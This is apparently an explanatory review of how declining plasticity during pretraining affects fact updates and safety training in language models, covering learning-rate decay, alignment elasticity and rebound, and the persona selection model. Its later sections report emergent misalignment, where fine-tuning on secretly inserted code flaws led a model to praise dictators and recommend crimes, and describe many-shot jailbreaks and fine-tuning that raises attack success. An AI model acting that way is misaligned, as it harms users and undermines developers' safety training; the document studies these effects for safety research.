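# Declining plasticity in language models: consequences for knowledge updates and safety post-training

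## How language models are trained, and what it means for plasticity to decline

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of a word). Developers train it in stages. The first stage is by far the largest and supplies most of what the model knows. Later, much smaller stages add recent information, correct mistakes and turn the model into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses dangerous requests. Plasticity is how readily a model learns something new from a given amount of further training. If plasticity declines during the first stage, corrections and safety training come when the model is hardest to change, and they may have less effect than developers expect.

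### The stages of training

In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus, mostly web pages. The result is a base model, which can continue a passage fluently. Midtraining is a shorter stage that uses selected or synthetic documents, often with a lot of mathematics, code and question answering. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example conversations. Many developers add preference tuning, which uses pairs of better and worse answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

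Few developers publish the size of each training stage, but the Allen Institute for AI does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives full figures for a model with 7 billion parameters, which the institute post-trained into three variants. The table covers Think, which reasons at length before it answers, and Instruct, which answers directly. It omits RL-Zero, which goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The last column gives the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model.

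| Stage | Amount of data | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.93 trillion tokens | peak 3 × 10⁻⁴, falling to 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Midtraining | 100 billion tokens | 2.07 × 10⁻⁴, falling to 0 |
| Long-context extension | 50 billion tokens | peak 2.07 × 10⁻⁴, falling to 0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 45.4 billion tokens (Think), 3.4 billion (Instruct) | 5 × 10⁻⁵ (Think), 8 × 10⁻⁵ (Instruct) |
| Preference tuning | 150,000 pairs (Think), 260,000 (Instruct) | 8 × 10⁻⁸ (Think), 1 × 10⁻⁶ (Instruct) |
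| Reinforcement learning | 104,869 prompts (Think), 171,950 (Instruct) | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |

Pretraining used about 130 times as many tokens as supervised fine-tuning for Think, and more than 1,700 times as many for Instruct. Safety examples are a small part of the fine-tuning data. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) used the Instruct conversations for their own models and report that about 150,000 of the 2.15 million were safety examples.

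The training stages can overlap in content. Ettinger and colleagues put instruction data and reasoning traces, both typical of post-training, into midtraining to prepare the model for post-training.

### Weights, gradients and learning-rate decay

What a model has learned sits in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. At each training step, the software compares the model's predictions with the text that actually came next and computes a loss, which is high when the model gave the right token a low probability. It then computes the gradient: for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. In its simplest form the update is

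new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient.

Common optimizers rescale the gradient before updating the weights, but the learning rate still sets the size of the step. When the learning rate is near zero, training on a document barely changes the weights, even if the model predicted the text poorly.

Developers usually change the learning rate during training. Under a cosine schedule, it falls along a smooth curve for most of the run. Under a warmup-stable-decay schedule, it stays high and then drops steeply near the end. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) explains why the drop helps using an analogy from earlier work, which compares the loss to a river valley. A high learning rate produces large steps, which carry the model downstream but also throw it from one side of the valley to the other. When the steps shrink, the model settles towards the river and the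 loss falls quickly.

The learning rate is usually low by the end of a training run, but it can rise again when the next stage begins. Olmo 3 ended pretraining at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ and began midtraining at about seven times that rate.

### How a model stores a fact

Most language models are transformers, which contain attention layers that move information between positions in the text and feed-forward layers that process each position separately. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models on invented biographies and drew on earlier work to describe how models recall facts. Suppose a model has to supply a person's birthplace. An early attention layer gathers the parts of the person's name at its last token. The feed-forward layers then act as a key-value store, using the pattern for the name as a key to retrieve what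 the model has learned about that person. A final attention layer selects the birthplace from this information.

These pairs share weights, unlike entries in a database, so storing a new pair can damage an old one. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned their models on new people, recall of the old ones collapsed within a few hundred steps. Attention patterns hardly changed, and a toy network without attention showed the same collapse, which suggests that the damage occurs in the feed-forward layers.

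### Plasticity and forgetting

Forgetting is the loss of earlier knowledge or behaviour through later training. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) traces the first demonstrations, in simple networks, to 1989 and 1990. Loss of plasticity makes a network slower to learn new things, and either problem can occur without the other.

Elsayed and Mahmood (2024), in *Addressing Loss of Plasticity and Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning*, define plasticity for a single training example. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, it is

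plasticity = max(1 − loss after the update ÷ loss before the update, 0).

If one update cuts the loss on an example from 4 to 3, plasticity is 0.25. Plasticity is 1 if the update reduces the loss to 0, and 0 if the update does not reduce it.

They also show forgetting and loss of plasticity in separate experiments. In one, a network classified images in a series of tasks that changed only the labels, so everything it learned about the images in one task could be reused in the next. With Adam, a standard optimizer, the network hardly improved from task to task because it kept forgetting and relearning. In the other experiment, each task scrambled the pixels in a new way. The network learned more and more slowly, and eventually did much worse than one that started from scratch on every task. Forgetting cannot easily explain this, since the network with no memory of earlier tasks did better.

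Forgetting and loss of plasticity are hard to separate outside such designs. *Utility-based Perturbed Gradient Descent* (2023) points out that most studies of forgetting use networks that are also losing plasticity, so the decline they measure reflects both. The classic demonstrations of plasticity loss also train networks on long series of distinct tasks, thousands of them in *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023). Language models are instead pretrained on one long stream of mixed text, so the result may not carry over to them.

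In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) use a more practical measure for language models, which is how well a model performs on a task after being fine-tuned on it. They varied weight decay, a setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 140 tokens per parameter, seven times the ratio that makes the best use of a fixed amount of computation. Of the values they tried, the standard 0.1 gave the lowest pretraining loss, but 0.3 gave the best results after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks. High scores after fine-tuning therefore don't simply reflect a better starting point, and a model's quality at the end of pretraining is a poor guide to how well it will take further training.

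### Rigid models and fragile models

Late training can give poor results either because the model is rigid and barely changes, or because it is fragile and changes easily but loses what it had already learned. Both kinds of model may score badly after fine-tuning, so "harder to fine-tune" could describe either.

The phrase comes from Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, whose evidence is mostly about fragility. They took checkpoints (saved copies from different points in pretraining) of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-1B and fine-tuned each to follow instructions. The checkpoint with 3 trillion tokens of pretraining was a better base model than the one with 2.3 trillion, but after fine-tuning it did up to 3% worse on a test of instruction following and about 2% worse on a test of science questions. To find out why, they added random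 noise of a fixed size to the weights of much smaller models. The longer the pretraining, the more the same noise damaged the model's predictions, which would not happen if the model resisted change. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo models showed no such drop after fine-tuning at up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining.

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, trace much of this fragility to learning-rate decay instead of the number of tokens alone. Their argument depends on sharpness, which is how steeply the loss curves upward around the model's current weights. In simple settings with a constant learning rate η, sharpness rises to about 2/η and stays near that value. Lowering η raises this limit, so the model can settle in a sharper region, where a step of a given size does more harm. The account fits SmolLM3, an open 3-billion-parameter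 model, whose sharpness stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and surged when decay began. Forgetting during fine-tuning jumped at the same point. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. Yano and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Training LLM Without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, test the effect of decay more directly by pretraining models of 1 and 8 billion parameters without it. These models did better after fine-tuning than models with the usual decay.

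This matters for safety training because the two conditions call for different remedies. Developers would need more data or larger steps to train a rigid model, but larger steps make a fragile model worse. For fragile models, Rofin and colleagues recommend fine-tuning at the smallest learning rate that still lets the model learn the task. Rigidity is also distinct from elasticity, which is the tendency of a fine-tuned model to return towards its pretraining behaviour during further training.

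### Adding a fact, replacing a fact, changing a disposition

Late training can have different aims, including adding a fact or replacing one. Adding a fact, such as the winner of a recent election, requires a new key-value pair, and the main danger is damage to existing pairs. Replacing a fact also requires the model to stop giving the old answer in every context that used to prompt it, even though thousands of pretraining documents may have supported that answer. The model might store the new answer but still use the old one.

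A disposition, meaning a tendency to behave a certain way across many situations, has no obvious single key. Honesty about one's own mistakes, for example, should show in a coding task as much as in a medical conversation. Tice and colleagues study dispositions by measuring what they call the alignment prior, which is the distribution of aligned and misaligned behaviour that a base model draws from when prompted to act as a given character, such as an AI assistant. They estimate it with thousands of short scenarios, each offering one aligned and one misaligned action. Showing that late training can add facts is only weak evidence that it can shift such a distribution.

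### Four explanations for a weak late change

Suppose an invented country, Velmora, moves its capital from Orvane to Tessick. A model was pretrained on text that gives Orvane as the capital. Its developer trains it further on a billion tokens of ordinary text, mixed with 2,000 news articles about the move. The developer then asks the model 100 questions, half of which ask for the capital and half of which depend on it indirectly, such as where a visitor should go to see Velmora's parliament. The model relies on Tessick in only 30 of its answers. Timing, volume, learning rate and coverage are all possible explanations.

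The timing explanation is that the articles came too late, after pretraining had made the model hard to change. To test this, the developer gives the same articles to checkpoints with one, three and six trillion tokens of pretraining. If timing is the cause, the score should fall with more pretraining, perhaps from 70 to 50 to 30. The comparison is fair only if the checkpoints differ in nothing else, but checkpoints from a single public run also differ in how far their learning rate has decayed. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses a cleaner design. It takes several checkpoints of one model, lets the learning rate of each decay to zero over 5 billion tokens, and then applies the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Two complications remain for Velmora. A later checkpoint has probably been trained on more passages about Orvane, so the developer should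 hold that number fixed. Rofin and colleagues also found that starting from a later, sharper checkpoint has the same effect as raising the fine-tuning learning rate, so the developer should try several learning rates at each checkpoint.

Another possible explanation is volume, meaning that 2,000 articles were too few. To test this, the developer keeps the six-trillion-token checkpoint and the learning rate the same, but replaces some of the ordinary text with another 18,000 articles about the move. If volume was the problem, the score should rise sharply even though the training happens just as late.

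The learning-rate explanation is that the steps were too small for the model to learn much from the articles. If so, training the same checkpoint on the same articles with larger steps should give a higher score. Evidence from real training runs makes this a serious alternative to the timing explanation. *Straight to Zero* (2025) found that models whose learning rate fell linearly to zero fitted batches from slightly before the end of training better than the very last ones. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) reports a direct test in which the same high-quality data went into a different tenth of each training run, and the best position was sometimes well before the end. In the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), extra curated data in the last 10% of training gave the best score of four runs under a warmup-stable-decay schedule,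 but slightly lowered the score under a cosine schedule. The developers conjecture that the cosine schedule's learning rate was too low by then for the model to adapt, but they have not tested this.

If the Velmora articles worked better earlier in pretraining, the cause could be either the timing or the higher learning rate. Midtraining is a better comparison because it comes after pretraining but often restarts at a higher learning rate. If the articles work better in midtraining than in the last steps of pretraining, timing cannot be the main obstacle.

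Coverage is poor when the training examples do not include the kind of case the test contains. If the model names Tessick in 30 of the 50 direct questions and in none of the indirect ones, it has learned the announcement without its consequences, which is a sign of poor coverage. The developer then keeps the total at 2,000 but replaces half the news articles with travel guides, embassy notices and court reports set in Tessick. If poor coverage was the cause, scores should improve mainly on the indirect questions.

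Tice and colleagues encountered this problem. They added pretraining documents in which AI systems behave well when tempted to deceive people or seize power, and they tested their models on the same dangers. Their post-training safety data, however, dealt mostly with requests for toxic content or dangerous information. After post-training, the model with the extra documents chose misaligned actions slightly more often than before, which Tice and colleagues attribute to the mismatch between the safety data and the tests. Judged by those tests alone, post-training would look too weak to improve on pretraining, even though its examples had hardly covered the behaviour being tested.

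## The view that late training cannot override pretraining

The most pessimistic view of late training holds that corrections and safety training can change a model only superficially. The argument is that plasticity falls during pretraining, so each late example changes the model less than an early one would have, and that late examples are very few compared with pretraining text. Late changes should therefore be weak, and a little further training should undo them. The view also draws support from experiments in which fine-tuning seemed to put a thin wrapper around old capabilities without removing them.

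The claims that late training has weak effects and that its effects are easy to reverse need separate evidence, since a strong change could still be easy to undo. Much of the evidence dates from 2024 and comes from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which are small by today's standards.

### Knowledge entropy

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, propose a mechanism that would make late models learn less. They build on the key-value picture of a feed-forward layer, which holds a large number m of memory vectors, v₁ to vₘ. For each token it computes a coefficient for every vector and outputs the weighted sum

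output = c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + cₘvₘ.

To see how evenly a layer uses its vectors, Kim and colleagues average the size of each coefficient over all the tokens in a sample of text, then divide by the total so that the averages add up to 1. If pᵢ is the resulting share of vector i, the entropy of the layer is

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + pₘ log pₘ).

Knowledge entropy is the sum of H over all layers. With natural logarithms, a layer that uses four vectors equally has an entropy of 1.39. If one vector has a 97% share and the other three have 1% each, the entropy is 0.17.

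This affects learning because the gradient for a memory vector is its coefficient multiplied by the gradient for the layer's output. Vectors with large coefficients therefore receive most of the update. If the same few vectors have the largest coefficients on every kind of text, new facts keep overwriting old ones and each other.

Kim and colleagues measured knowledge entropy in checkpoints of OLMo, an earlier series of open models from the Allen Institute, at 1 and 7 billion parameters. At both sizes, knowledge entropy fell throughout pretraining in every layer, and most in the last layer. They then trained each checkpoint further on about 205,000 biomedical texts mixed with 130 invented passages, each repeated ten times. Later checkpoints improved less on questions about the invented passages and lost more of their earlier performance on six standard benchmarks. Across checkpoints, knowledge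 entropy correlated with learning at 0.94 and with forgetting at −0.96.

These high correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because any two quantities that drift steadily during pretraining will correlate. Kim and colleagues got better evidence from an intervention. They took the final checkpoint, found the less active half of the memory vectors in each layer, and scaled up the weights that produce those vectors' coefficients. The altered model learned more of the new facts and forgot less. When they made these vectors even less active instead, both results got worse. However, the altered model still did worse than an unaltered checkpoint from mid-pretraining with similar knowledge entropy, so narrow use of memory can explain only part of the decline.

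Learning-rate decay may explain another part. Kim and colleagues define the stages of pretraining by position in the learning-rate schedule, so their latest checkpoints have also undergone the most decay. The pattern held at three learning rates for the further training, so a badly chosen rate there is an unlikely cause. But the earlier decay could still have affected the checkpoints themselves.

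### Do later checkpoints learn facts less well?

An earlier study of the same OLMo models, *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2024), found no clear decline. The researchers resumed pretraining from checkpoints at about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens, with the original data and optimizer state, but inserted passages about invented entities into some batches. They measured how much the log probability of a correct answer rose within 50 steps of each insertion. The gain was larger in the 7-billion-parameter model than in the 1-billion-parameter one, but it did not differ significantly between early and late checkpoints.

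The three 7-billion-parameter checkpoints resumed training at different learning rates (2.8 × 10⁻⁴, 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ and 1.0 × 10⁻⁴), which could have hidden a difference between them. Chang and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with one constant rate, and later checkpoints still showed no advantage. They found that more pretraining does not make a model better at acquiring facts. Kim and colleagues cite this study as evidence that late models have more trouble learning, which is a stronger claim than the result supports.

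The two studies may disagree because they tested models at different stages and under different conditions. Chang and colleagues stopped at 1.5 trillion tokens, while Kim and colleagues followed the 7-billion-parameter model to the end of its run, at roughly 2.3 trillion. Kim and colleagues also switched the model to a new kind of text and a new learning rate, as a developer would in practice, whereas Chang and colleagues changed little except the inserted passages. A model late in pretraining may learn a fact as readily as an early one if its training otherwise continues unchanged.

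Chang and colleagues' results on forgetting give the pessimistic view more support. After a passage was last inserted into the training data, the gain from it faded in proportion to the logarithm of the number of further steps. For the checkpoint trained on 500 billion tokens, their fitted line implies that memory of a repeated passage's exact wording would vanish after about 100 billion tokens of ordinary pretraining. When they cut the batch size from 2,048 sequences to 128, the figure fell to about 3 billion. Late training often uses small batches, so facts that appear only briefly then may need repetition to survive. At a constant learning rate, however, the speed of forgetting showed no consistent trend from early to late checkpoints, so forgetting affects any fact that stops appearing, whenever the model learned it.

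### A direct measurement in small models

Stronger evidence for falling plasticity comes from *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, June 2026). The researchers trained eight models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, excluding embeddings. They trained each model on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens per language, then repeated the cycle. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not in the main run, and recorded how quickly its loss fell. The learning rate was constant except for a short warmup at the start of each language, so learning-rate decay cannot explain the results.

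Most of the models at first became slightly better at learning Vietnamese, with a gain of a little over 1.5% for the largest. The trend eventually reversed in every model. The reversal came straight after the first cycle at 5 and 12 million parameters, and only after the seventh at 83 million. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues fitted a formula for its timing:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269,

where P is the number of parameters and T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks before the reversal. For 1 billion parameters this gives 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. For 7 billion it gives about 9 trillion tokens. These figures roughly match the overtraining results for OLMo, which showed a drop at 1 billion parameters but not at 7 billion.

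The three smallest models also lost plasticity when trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages. This weakens the objection that plasticity loss appears only when training switches between tasks.

For large models, though, the formula is fairly reassuring. Olmo 3, which has 7 billion parameters, would have finished its 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining well before the reversal. A model with 70 billion parameters would reach it after about 60 trillion tokens, although that figure extrapolates to more than 200 times the size of the largest model in the study. The reversal is also only the point where more pretraining stops helping. On the constant mixture, the 27-million-parameter model needed 475 billion tokens before it learned Vietnamese more slowly than it had near the start.

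All of these runs used the standard weight decay of 0.1. Han and colleagues found that higher values improved results on tasks that included safety fine-tuning, so the reversal may come later under other settings. The cause is also unclear. In the 53-million-parameter model, more than 95% of the feed-forward units in one layer became nearly inactive, much like the narrowing Kim and colleagues describe. But the 12-million-parameter model kept losing plasticity after its share of inactive units stopped rising.

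### Overtraining and careful fine-tuning

The overtraining experiments of Springer and colleagues mainly provide evidence of fragility, but also some evidence that models late in pretraining learn less. To remove the effect of learning-rate decay, they pretrained small models on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens and decayed each model's learning rate to zero. They then fine-tuned the models on several tasks, choosing the best learning rate for each case. In their main 30-million-parameter model, long pretraining eventually worsened predictions of ordinary web text after fine-tuning on mathematics, code and two classification tasks. It worsened performance on the fine-tuning task itself only for the two classification tasks. A rigid model should struggle with the new task, so most of these results fit fragility better than rigidity.

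Springer and colleagues explain the fragility with a simple linear network, which learns features of its data one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. They add random noise with variance γ² to the weights, as a stand-in for later training. If the data have d dimensions and feature n has strength σₙ, learning that feature changes the noisy network's loss by at least

(2dγ² − σₙ) × σₙ.

For strong features this bound is negative, so the loss can fall. Once σₙ drops below 2dγ², the bound is positive, and each further feature increases the damage from noise by more than it otherwise reduces the loss.

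Fragility can still lead to weak late changes if developers fine-tune gently to protect a model's existing abilities. In the linear network, a penalty on large weight changes protects earlier learning but leaves the network worse at the new task. Gentle fine-tuning may similarly limit how far safety training can change a fragile model. This trade-off is not always severe. Springer and colleagues note that if the best learning rate for the new task falls quickly enough with longer pretraining, the model can improve on both old and new tasks.

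### Elasticity

Late training uses little data compared with pretraining, as this view assumes. Safety conversations make up about 7% of the Olmo 3 Instruct fine-tuning data. If they are of average length, they contain some 240 million tokens, and pretraining used about 25,000 times as many. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that such a ratio makes models elastic, so that further training easily reverses their alignment.

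The argument treats a language model as a compression program. A model that predicts text well can store it in little space, because an ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for a token with probability p. A token with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and one with probability 1/8 takes three. The compression rate is the compressed length divided by the original length, so lower is better. Training a model to predict a dataset amounts to lowering that dataset's compression rate.

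Ji and colleagues represent each dataset as a tree of possible responses, with a probability on every branch. A model of limited size captures only the top layers of the tree. When the model learns from several datasets, they assume that it compresses all of them together, using an average weighted by size. For pretraining data D₁, alignment data D₂ and some later fine-tuning data D₃, the probability of a branch is

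p = (|D₁|p₁ + |D₂|p₂ + |D₃|p₃) ÷ (|D₁| + |D₂| + |D₃|),

where |D| is the size of a dataset.

The theorem describes what happens as D₃ grows from almost nothing. Let k be the ratio of pretraining to alignment data, |D₁| ÷ |D₂|, and let l be the ratio of later fine-tuning to alignment data, |D₃| ÷ |D₂|. Ji and colleagues assume that the datasets are independent and that their probabilities follow the same heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few responses are far more common than the rest. They work with a normalised compression rate, which is a constant minus the ordinary rate. When k is very large and l is very small, they conclude that

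change for alignment data ≈ constant × k × change for pretraining data.

Suppose a developer pretrains a model on 10 trillion tokens and aligns it on 1 billion, so k = 10,000. A customer then fine-tunes it on 10 million unrelated tokens, so l = 0.01. If this shifts the compression rate of the pretraining data by one millionth, it shifts the rate of the alignment data by about one hundredth, up to a constant factor. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end. The larger dataset is like the stiffer spring, which stretches much less under the same force.

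### What the theorem leaves out

The formula for the joint probability does not depend on the order of training, so it gives the same result whether the alignment data come after pretraining, before it, or scattered throughout it. The theorem therefore concerns the volume of alignment data and cannot show that late data are at a disadvantage. If volume were the only problem, a developer could solve it by adding more alignment data at the end.

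Joint compression also greatly understates the effect of late training. Suppose a dangerous request is equally common in both datasets, and is refused 1% of the time in the pretraining text and always in the alignment data. With k = 10,000 and no further fine-tuning, the joint model would refuse in (10,000 × 0.01 + 1) ÷ 10,001 of cases, or about 1.01%. Real chat models refuse far more often. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested two that complied with only 2.1% and 3.2% of attack prompts before further fine-tuning. Training in sequence evidently gives recent data much more influence than its share of the total would suggest.

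The theorem also implies that, for a given amount of alignment data and later fine-tuning, more pretraining should make alignment slightly more stable in absolute terms, which is the opposite of the usual reading. According to the formulas at the end of the proof, the change for alignment data is roughly proportional to 1/k, and the change for pretraining data to 1/k². Raising k from 1,000 to 10,000 therefore makes the alignment change ten times smaller and the pretraining change a hundred times smaller. The ratio between them becomes ten times larger only because the pretraining change shrinks more.

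Even the direction of the change is in doubt. Ji and colleagues prove that the normalised compression rate rises, and they interpret the rise as damage. But the normalised rate is a constant minus the compression rate, and a lower compression rate is better, so the rise should mean better compression. The case for elasticity therefore depends on their experiments.

### Resistance and rebound

Ji and colleagues first tested whether models resist alignment. They fine-tuned a base model on one dataset, saved a version after each third of the data, and collected each version's answers to new prompts. They then trained the earlier version on the later version's answers (the forward direction) and the later version on the earlier version's answers (the inverse direction). They treated a lower training loss as a sign that the change was easier. The table shows results for the first two saved versions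 on Alpaca, a general instruction-following dataset, and BeaverTails, a safety dataset.

| Base model | Fine-tuning data | Forward loss | Inverse loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | Alpaca | 0.2018 | 0.1589 |
| Llama3-8B | Alpaca | 0.2573 | 0.2540 |
| Llama2-7B | BeaverTails | 0.2809 | 0.2730 |
| Llama3-8B | BeaverTails | 0.2156 | 0.2097 |

The inverse loss was lower in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets. The gap ranged from 21% for Llama2-7B on Alpaca to about 1% for Llama3-8B on the same data. A pull towards pretraining could explain this consistency, but there are other possible causes. The two directions use different answers as training data, and if the later version produces less predictable answers, the forward loss will be higher regardless of how easily the model changes. The later version has also already passed through the earlier version's state, which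 may make that state easier to return to.

The rebound experiments are closer to the practical worry. Ji and colleagues trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of desirable behaviour, either safe answers or positive film reviews, then fine-tuned them on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models with more desirable training began the second stage with better scores but lost them faster and ended up with worse scores than the others. The fast initial fall and later levelling off fit a return to pretraining behaviour, but models returning to the same behaviour should end up with the same scores, not switch places.

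To see whether more pretraining strengthens the rebound, Ji and colleagues repeated the test on checkpoints of TinyLlama, a small open model, pretrained on 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 trillion tokens. The initial fall was fastest at 3.0 trillion, and checkpoints at 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0 trillion showed the same trend. These results are the most direct experimental support for the claim that longer pretraining makes alignment less durable.

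Ji and colleagues do not report the learning rates of these checkpoints, and the result could depend on them. If TinyLlama's learning rate was falling, it would have decayed the most by the checkpoint with 3.0 trillion tokens. If this decay makes models fragile, as Rofin and colleagues argue, that checkpoint could lose its alignment fastest even if the number of tokens made no difference.

### Later work on elasticity

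Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, explain rebound without assuming a pull towards pretraining. They define a model's alignment score as the probability that it produces an aligned answer, and derive how one step of supervised fine-tuning changes that score. One part of the change comes from the training examples. The other, which they call the rebound force, comes from the model's own current predictions, because each step lowers the probability of what the model already expects and raises that of the training text. In the simplest version of their formula,

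rebound = −a × C⁺ + (1 − a) × C⁻,

where a is the probability of an aligned answer. C⁺ is the sum of the squared next-token probabilities among aligned answers, which is high when those answers all look alike. C⁻ is the same quantity for answers that are not aligned. A negative result pushes the model away from alignment.

If a model has a = 0.9 and C⁻ = 0.1, and nearly all its refusals begin with the same words, so that C⁺ = 0.8, its rebound is −0.71. If its aligned answers were more varied, with C⁺ = 0.2, the rebound would be only −0.17. A badly behaved model with the reverse profile would have a rebound of +0.71, towards alignment. Ji and colleagues had also seen rebound in that direction when they trained models on negative reviews and then on positive ones.

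The amount of pretraining data doesn't appear in this formula, though it could still matter indirectly. Kim and colleagues found that OLMo's next-token predictions became more concentrated as pretraining went on, and more concentrated predictions could strengthen the rebound. No experiment has yet separated this possibility from learning-rate decay as an explanation for the TinyLlama results.

Huang and colleagues also found that after later fine-tuning had weakened a model's aligned behaviour, a second round of alignment training restored it faster than the first had established it. They saw this in safety training, in sentiment tasks and in models that had become broadly misaligned after narrow fine-tuning. A reversal in behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the effects of the original training are gone.

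Bach and colleagues show that the choice of later data matters as well as the amount. They fine-tuned two safety-trained chat models on 3,000 harmless examples from the same dataset, varying only which examples they chose. The success rate of attacks on Qwen-2.5-7B rose from 2.1% to 18.4% after training on the examples that produced the largest gradients, and to 5.8% after training on examples with middling gradients. The large-gradient examples also left the model's predictions closer to those of its base version, as elasticity would suggest. There is weaker evidence that the gradients of these examples point back towards the base model's weights, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.41 in parts of the final layer and none in the middle layers.

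The harmful examples were mostly tasks with very short answers, which conflict with the long replies that chat models usually give. Filtering them out requires no extra safety data or change to pretraining. After four successive fine-tuning tasks, attacks on a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, succeeded 6.0% of the time with the filter and 16.6% without it.

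## The view that post-training selects a character learned in pretraining

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) treat what a model learned in pretraining as material for safety training, whereas the pessimistic view treats it as an obstacle. They work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and they credit the idea to several earlier writers. On their account, a model learns during pretraining to simulate many characters, which they call personas. Post-training then elicits and refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character users mostly deal with. If they are right, a model that has become hard to change could still be easy to redirect, because safety training would mostly choose among things the model has already learned.

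### Training examples as evidence about a character

To predict stories, forum arguments and political speeches well, a model has to keep track of what the people in them know and want. A base model can therefore serve as a crude assistant without post-training. Given a document laid out as a conversation between a user and an Assistant, it writes the Assistant's next line much as it would write a line for any character in a novel. Marks and colleagues argue that roughly the same thing happens after post-training, except that the Assistant is a much more definite character.

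Marks and colleagues describe the change as an update to a probability distribution. Pretraining leaves open whether the Assistant is helpful, rude or manipulative. Each training example then raises the weight of the characters who would probably have given that answer and lowers the weight of the others:

new weight of a character ∝ old weight × probability that this character would give the answer.

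Suppose a developer trains a model on answers that slip a security flaw into a program when nobody asked for one.

| Character | Weight before | Chance of adding such a flaw | Weight after one example | Weight after two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent and honest | 90% | 1% | 39% | 3% |
| Careless | 9% | 10% | 39% | 26% |
| Malicious | 1% | 50% | 22% | 72% |

The malicious character's weight rises from 1% to 72%, although neither example mentions harming anyone. If the user had asked for insecure code to show a class, all three characters would have supplied it about equally often, and the weights would hardly have changed. A character that starts with a weight of zero stays at zero no matter how many examples the developer adds.

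Real fine-tuning changes a model less completely than the formula implies. Under the formula, a few thousand such examples would leave almost nothing but the malicious character. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a set of 48, as Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. Marks and colleagues themselves think it somewhat too strong to say that fine-tuning is only this kind of updating.

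They also say that training still leaves a distribution over possible Assistants rather than a single, fixed one, and that the prompt can shift this distribution further. This is how they explain jailbreaks that fill a long prompt with examples of the Assistant complying with harmful requests. The examples are overwhelming evidence that this Assistant complies with everything.

### Narrow training with broad effects

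The insecure-code experiment is the best-known case of emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model misbehave in unrelated situations. The model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes. Marks and colleagues' explanation is that a person who secretly sabotages code is more likely than others to hold such views. The same reasoning applies to harmless traits. A model trained to use archaic names for birds also stated that the United States has 38 states, as if it were writing in the nineteenth century.

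Training on plain statements about a character can have similar effects. Berglund and colleagues (2023), cited by Marks and colleagues, trained a model on many paraphrases of the claim that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to act as Pangolin, the model responded in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. One would expect this if the model uses everything it has learned about a character to write that character's lines.

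Most of these explanations came after the results, and the theory could often have explained the opposite result too. The illustration above assumes that careless programmers seldom write such flaws. If careless programmers wrote these flaws half the time, as the malicious character does, the careless character would end up with about 90% of the weight and the malicious one could never pass 10%, so the theory would have predicted carelessness rather than malice. The theory makes a firm prediction only if someone can estimate beforehand what sort of person writes the training text. The bird names come closer to meeting this condition, since few people today would use them.

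Nadaf also considers a rival explanation, the accumulation account, in which the weight changes that serve the narrow task may happen to affect other behaviour without any character connecting the two. To test this, Nadaf looked for a representation of character in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. The model processed identical answers twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the same speaker as cautious. Because the answers were identical, differences in the model's activity reflected the character described in the prompt. Across four unrelated subjects, these differences lay along largely the same few directions.

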